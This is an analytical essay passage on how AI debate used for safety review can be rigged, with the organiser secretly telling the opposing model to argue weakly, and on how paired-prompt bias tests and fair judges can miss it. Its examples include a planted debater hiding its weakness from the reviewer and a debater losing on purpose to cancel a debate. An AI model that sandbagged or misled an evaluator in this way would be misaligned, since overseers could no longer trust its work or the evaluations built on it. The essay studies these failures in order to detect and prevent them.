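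The researchers identified possible sources of bias in the trials' doses, choice of patients, statistics and reporting. An unsuitable dose can make the competitor's drug the weak side even when patients and doctors follow the protocol. A reader of one trial might find each choice defensible. The pattern becomes suspicious only when someone compares many trials and records who paid for each.

The three results in the title also form a cycle, so they can't all reflect a single ranking of the drugs. If olanzapine is better than risperidone, and risperidone is better than quetiapine, then olanzapine should be better than quetiapine. Elo ratings also put competitors in a single order, so no set of ratings can fit a cycle. Cycles in debate can arise without rigging, since one style of argument may work especially well against another. But if each organiser's product keeps winning that organiser's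 contests, unequal contests are a more likely explanation.

A reviewer could look for lopsided debates by collecting many about two competing companies' coding assistants, including some that each company arranged and some that neither did. If each company's debates favour its own product, at least some of them are probably lopsided, even if every transcript looks fair. The comparison wouldn't show whether anyone meant to rig them. It also requires a record of many debates, including those the companies would prefer not to publish.

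## Even-handed judging and knowledge of how the exchange was arranged

People use "even-handed" for two different duties, a judge's duty to hold both sides to the same standards and an author's duty to argue both sides with equal care. The company's reviewer may judge perfectly fairly, but the company, which instructs both models, has not had them argue with equal care. The transcript is therefore missing the objection about passwords, and fair judging can't restore it.

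Researchers who use AI judges often have to keep the judging fair and make sure that both sides argue wholeheartedly. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. For fairness, they reversed the order of the two cases half the time and limited each case to 100 words, so that judges could not reward length. They also had another copy of the model check that neither side conceded to the other.

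These precautions did not make the judges neutral. The researchers always allowed a neutral answer or a tie, and models often chose it when answering the questions directly, but they took sides much more often as judges or debaters. AI judges of debates also tended to keep their initial view, whichever models were debating. Reversing the order removes one kind of bias, but a judge may still start with an opinion.

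### Fair judges and stacked exchanges

Suppose a judge scores each case from 0 to 10 and sides with the higher score. The best case for the coding assistant's safety deserves a 6, and the best case against it, which includes the missing password tests, deserves an 8. But the company's second model follows its instruction and presents a case that deserves only a 3. The table compares an even-handed judge with one who favors the company by adding three points to its side.

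| | Even-handed judge | Judge who adds three points for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Fair exchange | 6 against 8: rejects the claim | 9 against 8: approves it |
| Stacked exchange | 6 against 3: approves it | 9 against 3: approves it |

The usual checks expose a biased judge in a fair exchange. When someone hides the company's name, the three extra points disappear and the verdict changes. The same checks find nothing when a fair judge scores a stacked exchange, because 6 beats 3 in either order and under any names. The company could then pay for an audit of its reviewer and truthfully report that the reviewer showed no bias.

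When the judge is biased and the exchange is also rigged, correcting the judge's bias does not change the verdict. An investigator who removes the bias and sees the same result might conclude that the verdict was sound.

A judge who disliked the company and took four points off its score would reject the claim in both exchanges, by 2 to 8 and by 2 to 3. That verdict would be right here, but only by luck, because the judge's prejudice has nothing to do with whether anyone rigged the debate. The same judge would also reject many good products, so prejudice is a poor defence against rigging.

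An organiser may even prefer a fair judge. To win over a prejudiced judge, the company would have to learn what the judge dislikes. An even-handed judge sides with the better of two cases, so the company only needs to make sure the case against it is worse.

### Arguing both sides with equal care

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model writes even-handedly about politics. The model receives paired prompts on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican, and a grader compares the two responses. Anthropic published the test while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

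The main score measures whether the model helps equally with both requests. The grader looks for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Separate scores record how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts included requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

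| Model | Even-handedness | Standing instructions during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its usual ones |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its usual ones, which ask for even-handedness |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its usual ones, which ask for even-handedness |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its usual ones |

The top four scores are too close to rank. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is also hard to interpret, because Claude had instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will debate under different instructions, since the company could choose a model that scored 97% and then tell it to argue weakly.

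Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the responses, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had other models grade some of the pairs. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Graders that agree can still make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair in which one response looked helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request, much like the responses of the company's second model.

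A model can also have a high average and still be one-sided on the topics that matter. If 94% means that 6% of the pairs were uneven, 81 pairs were uneven. Each topic had nine pairs, so a model could get that score while arguing one-sidedly in every pair on nine of the 150 topics. Anthropic weighted all pairs equally and tested mainly American politics. It also tested only single responses to short prompts, but a debater's weakness may appear only when it has to answer an opponent.

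The score for acknowledging opposing views would not carry over to debate. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of responses. Such caveats make an essay fairer to its reader, but they are concessions in a debate, so Radharapu and colleagues used a second model to prevent them. A debater that added caveats only when criticising the product would be weak on that side.

Paired prompts still suit exchanges in which one author or model writes both sides. They show whether the two cases received similar care, but not whether a weakness was deliberate or accidental. The grader also compares the cases only with each other, so a case that omits its best argument may well pass if it matches the other in length, detail and tone.

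OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead uses prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and evaluates kinds of bias that OpenAI had observed in its models. Realistic conditions would matter for debaters too, since a planted debater may argue well in every test that doesn't involve the product.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that by default it wants Claude to be even-handed on political and social topics, to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off this default, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice, so one-sided argument is acceptable in itself.

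Arguing an assigned side counts as honest when it is what Anthropic calls a performative assertion, one that "both speakers know" is not a direct expression of the speaker's own view. Here, the safety reviewer knows that the second model is arguing an assigned side but not that it has been told to argue badly. Anthropic also wants Claude never to create false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implicature, and forbids operators to have it deceive users in ways that could harm them. Presenting a deliberately weak case to the reviewer as a real one seems to break these rules.

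A researcher testing whether judges notice a weak side could legitimately make the same request, since Anthropic accepts deceptive scenarios for genuine AI safety testing. The model would write the same weak objections in both cases and usually couldn't verify which case it was in. Whether the exchange deceives anyone depends on what the organiser tells the judge, which the debater may never learn.

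Under the constitution, Claude may decline to reveal instructions that an operator wants kept confidential, but it should not deny having them. The reviewer could therefore ask the second model whether it has confidential instructions. A yes would be only a weak clue that the debate is rigged, because many ordinary products have such instructions too.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version keeps the rule that models should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one merely because the person seems to want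 to hear it.

That rule is relevant to accidental weakness. Suppose the company didn't tell its second model to lose, but the model softened its objections because it guessed that the company wanted its product to win, though nobody had said so. The rule is less clearly useful against an organiser who states that preference in the prompt.

The update does not seem to have changed much here. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The earlier rules listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* already included taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Published aims are also weak evidence of how models behave. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of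 updated AI model guidelines*.

### What hidden names conceal

Hiding the debaters' names is a sensible way to make judging fairer. A reviewer who knows which side the company favours might trust that side too much or too little, and an AI judge might prefer a model from its own developer. If the transcript shows only "Debater A" and "Debater B", the judge has to rely on the arguments.

But names can be evidence of rigging. In the antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues compared, only someone who knew which company had paid for each trial could see the suspicious pattern. A reviewer with an anonymous transcript can't tell that one company chose both debaters, or that Debater B is an early version of that company's model. The reviewer also can't look up how Debater B did in earlier debates where it had to criticise the company.

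Two people could divide the work so that the judging stays even-handed and the evaluation still takes account of how the exchange was arranged. A reviewer judges the anonymous arguments and records a verdict. An inspector, who knows how the company chose and instructed the debaters but doesn't know the verdict, decides whether the exchange was a fair test. The verdict counts only if the inspector accepts the exchange. The reviewer's opinion of the company then can't affect how they score the arguments, and a persuasive favoured side can't make the inspector more lenient.

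If one person has to both judge the arguments and inspect how the exchange was arranged, the order matters. A reviewer who learns at the start that the company assigned the opponent its role may dismiss even the opponent's good objections, as people tended to do with an open devil's advocate. If the reviewer learns this only after reaching a verdict, they may excuse a questionable arrangement to defend that verdict. I would still give the reviewer the arguments first, since a written verdict at least lets others see later what changed and why. Having a separate inspector is better than either order.

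### A lawsuit with one real side

Courts have long had to deal with opponents who secretly want the same result. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant named Roach had sued his landlord, Johnson, in Indiana, claiming that his rent was above the wartime limit under the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 and demanding triple damages. Johnson replied that the Act was unconstitutional. The federal government joined the case to defend the Act, but the trial judge agreed with Johnson and dismissed the suit.

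Before the judge formally entered his order, the government asked him to reopen the case because the suit was collusive. Its evidence was a sworn statement from the tenant, who said he had brought a "friendly suit" under a fictitious name at Johnson's request. He had never hired, paid or met the lawyer who appeared for him. He had not read the complaint, and he learned from a local newspaper how much money he was demanding.

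Johnson did not deny any of this and admitted that his own lawyer had undertaken to find the tenant a lawyer. The tenant did not know who had paid the $15 filing fee, but Johnson had assured him that the suit would cost him nothing. The Supreme Court relied on the facts that the tenant had paid none of the expenses, had no control over the case and took no active part in it. It did not say outright that Johnson had paid.

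The trial judge refused to reopen the case, and the government appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out his ruling and ordered him to dismiss the suit as collusive, without deciding whether the Act was constitutional. The suit lacked the "honest and actual antagonistic assertion of rights" that the Court considered essential, especially when a court rules on an Act of Congress. In 1944, in *Bowles v. Willingham*, the Court upheld the Act's rent provisions in a case that the parties actually contested.

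Nobody had given the trial judge false facts, and the government expressly did not claim otherwise. Likewise, every sentence the second model writes in the company's debate may be accurate. The trial judge had also read the government's serious defence of the Act. The Supreme Court still refused to let the ruling stand because of how the parties had arranged the suit, regardless of the quality of the arguments.

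The court record contained one warning sign the judge could have noticed: nobody filed a brief for the tenant. The other signs came from outside the record, and they emerged only because a third party with its own interest in the outcome investigated and the tenant told the truth. A product review may have no such third party, and a planted model's account of its own motives is much less reliable than a sworn statement.

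Varat, in *Collusive Suit*, explains that American federal courts dismiss a suit if the parties invented the dispute, if both want the same ruling, or if one party controls or finances both sides. They can still accept a guilty plea, or rule against a defendant who never responds, because the parties' ultimate interests remain opposed. The equivalent in a debate would be a critic that tries to win but finds nothing wrong with the answer and says so.

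AI developers could not adopt the rule unchanged, because one company usually runs and pays for both debaters, and in self-play they are the same model. A ban on common control would disqualify nearly all debate training, including experiments in which opposed rewards gave both sides a reason to win. It would be more useful to check whether the party that benefits from the verdict also decides how hard its opponent tries.

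### When a defence is too weak to count

If nobody will defend a position, a court can appoint someone who will. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), a law firm argued that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and the government agreed. The Supreme Court appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to defend the structure. He lost, but the justices had heard the case for it from someone neither party had chosen.

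Courts also must decide when a lawyer who did appear was too weak for the result to stand. *Strickland v. Washington* (1984) sets the usual test for criminal cases in the United States. The defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the errors. Courts strongly presume that the lawyer acted reasonably.

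The company's reviewer would find this test hard to use, because showing that the second model's errors mattered would require knowing what a competent opponent would have said. A presumption of competence would also help the company, because choosing to criticise the number of test programs looks like an ordinary tactical decision.

In *United States v. Cronic*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court described three situations so bad that a defendant need not prove any effect on the result: the defendant has no lawyer at a critical stage, the lawyer entirely fails to subject the prosecution's case to "meaningful adversarial testing", or even a competent lawyer could hardly be effective.

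Cronic's own circumstances did not qualify automatically, and the Court required evidence of specific errors by his lawyer. He was charged with a fraud involving more than $9 million. The government had investigated for over four years, while his court-appointed lawyer, a young property specialist who had never tried a case before a jury, had 25 days to prepare. In *Bell v. Cone* (2002), the Court added that a lawyer's failure to test the prosecution's case must be complete for the rule to apply. An organiser could therefore stay outside the *Cronic* rule by having the weak side raise one or two minor objections, as the company did.

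These tests mostly concern accidental weakness, such as inexperience or poor preparation. A lawyer with divided loyalties is closer to a planted opponent, and courts treat divided loyalty more strictly. Under *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980), a defendant who shows that a real conflict of interest harmed the lawyer's performance does not have to show that the result would otherwise have been different.

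A reviewer could borrow that rule. If it is clear that the company told its opponent to hold back, the reviewer should be able to refuse to rely on the debate without identifying the missing objection. Without evidence about the arrangement, the reviewer has to meet a standard like the one in *Strickland* and find the objection first.

### When the weak side should lose

An author who works equally hard on both sides of a question with a clear answer should end up with one strong case and one weak one. If the two cases come out equally convincing, the author has probably created what journalists call false balance, by exaggerating the evidence for the false answer or leaving out some of the evidence for the true one.

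Requiring the two sides to be equally strong can therefore weaken one of them. Suppose the coding assistant is safe and the evidence for this is excellent. A debate organiser who wants an even contest might tell the first model to leave out its best test results. The judge would then see two similarly strong cases and be less confident that the assistant is safe than the full evidence warrants.

Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence on both sides is similarly strong, which is reasonable when a policy dispute is mainly about values. On a factual question, this check could reward false balance. Anthropic's guidance for Claude partly avoids the problem because it calls for factual accuracy on every topic, but for several perspectives only where there is no consensus.

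Judges can make a similar mistake by ruling for whichever side argues badly. Suppose one side argues badly in each of 100 debates. In 90 of them it is honestly defending a wrong answer, and in the other ten the organiser has weakened a side that is right. A judge who always rules for the stronger case makes ten mistakes, while one who suspects rigging every time and rules for the weak side makes 90. Finding that a debate was rigged is a reason to stop relying on it, but the weak side's answer still needs evidence of its own.

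A judge could avoid both kinds of mistake by refusing to decide any of the 100 debates, but would then give no answer in the 90 where the stronger side was right. Debaters might also learn to exploit the policy. If a bad enough performance cancels the debate, a debater that expects to lose does better by arguing badly on purpose. To remove this incentive, the organiser should rerun a suspicious debate with a different opponent.

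### Disclosure, independent selection and discounting

The easiest remedy is for the company to tell the reviewer who chose the debaters, which versions it used, what instructions and documents each received, and how many drafts each could write. In the running example, this would expose the rigging at once, but it would expose much less if the weakness came from training.

The company should also disclose the debates it decided not to submit. In the earlier calculation, an honest opponent of a false claim offered only weak objections 20% of the time. If the company ran ten such debates independently, the chance that at least one of them contained only weak objections would be

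1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The company could then send that transcript to the reviewer with full and truthful details of both debaters. Both sides would have done their best, and an inspector who examined only that debate would find nothing wrong. But the company would have rigged the evidence by choosing which debate to show.

Independent selection deals with more of these problems. If the reviewer chooses the opponent, instructs it and receives every transcript, the company can't weaken the opponent or hide the debates it loses. The company can still pay, as long as payment gives it no say in who argues or how. But it could withhold documents, so independent selection works best when the company also discloses what it knows about its product.

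If neither is possible, the reviewer can discount the result. The simplest way is to treat the debate as a consultancy, considering whatever evidence from the first model the reviewer can check and giving no weight to the second model's failure to answer it. Proof of rigging may also count against the claim itself. But discounting the result can't supply the objection about passwords, so a reviewer with no other remedy should usually withhold approval.

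For a decision as serious as approving a product, I would normally require independent selection and use disclosure to check that the selection was in fact independent. Disclosure alone may be enough for low-stakes evaluations, where a wrong verdict is easy to correct and organisers have less to gain from rigging.

An AI judge may need explicit permission to withhold a verdict. In early trials by Radharapu and colleagues, GPT-4o often picked one of the answers offered instead of staying neutral, but models seemed more willing to stay neutral when the prompt gave that option. A reviewer who sends the company's transcript to an AI judge should therefore say explicitly that the judge may answer that the exchange does not settle the question, and should also explain how the company arranged the debate.
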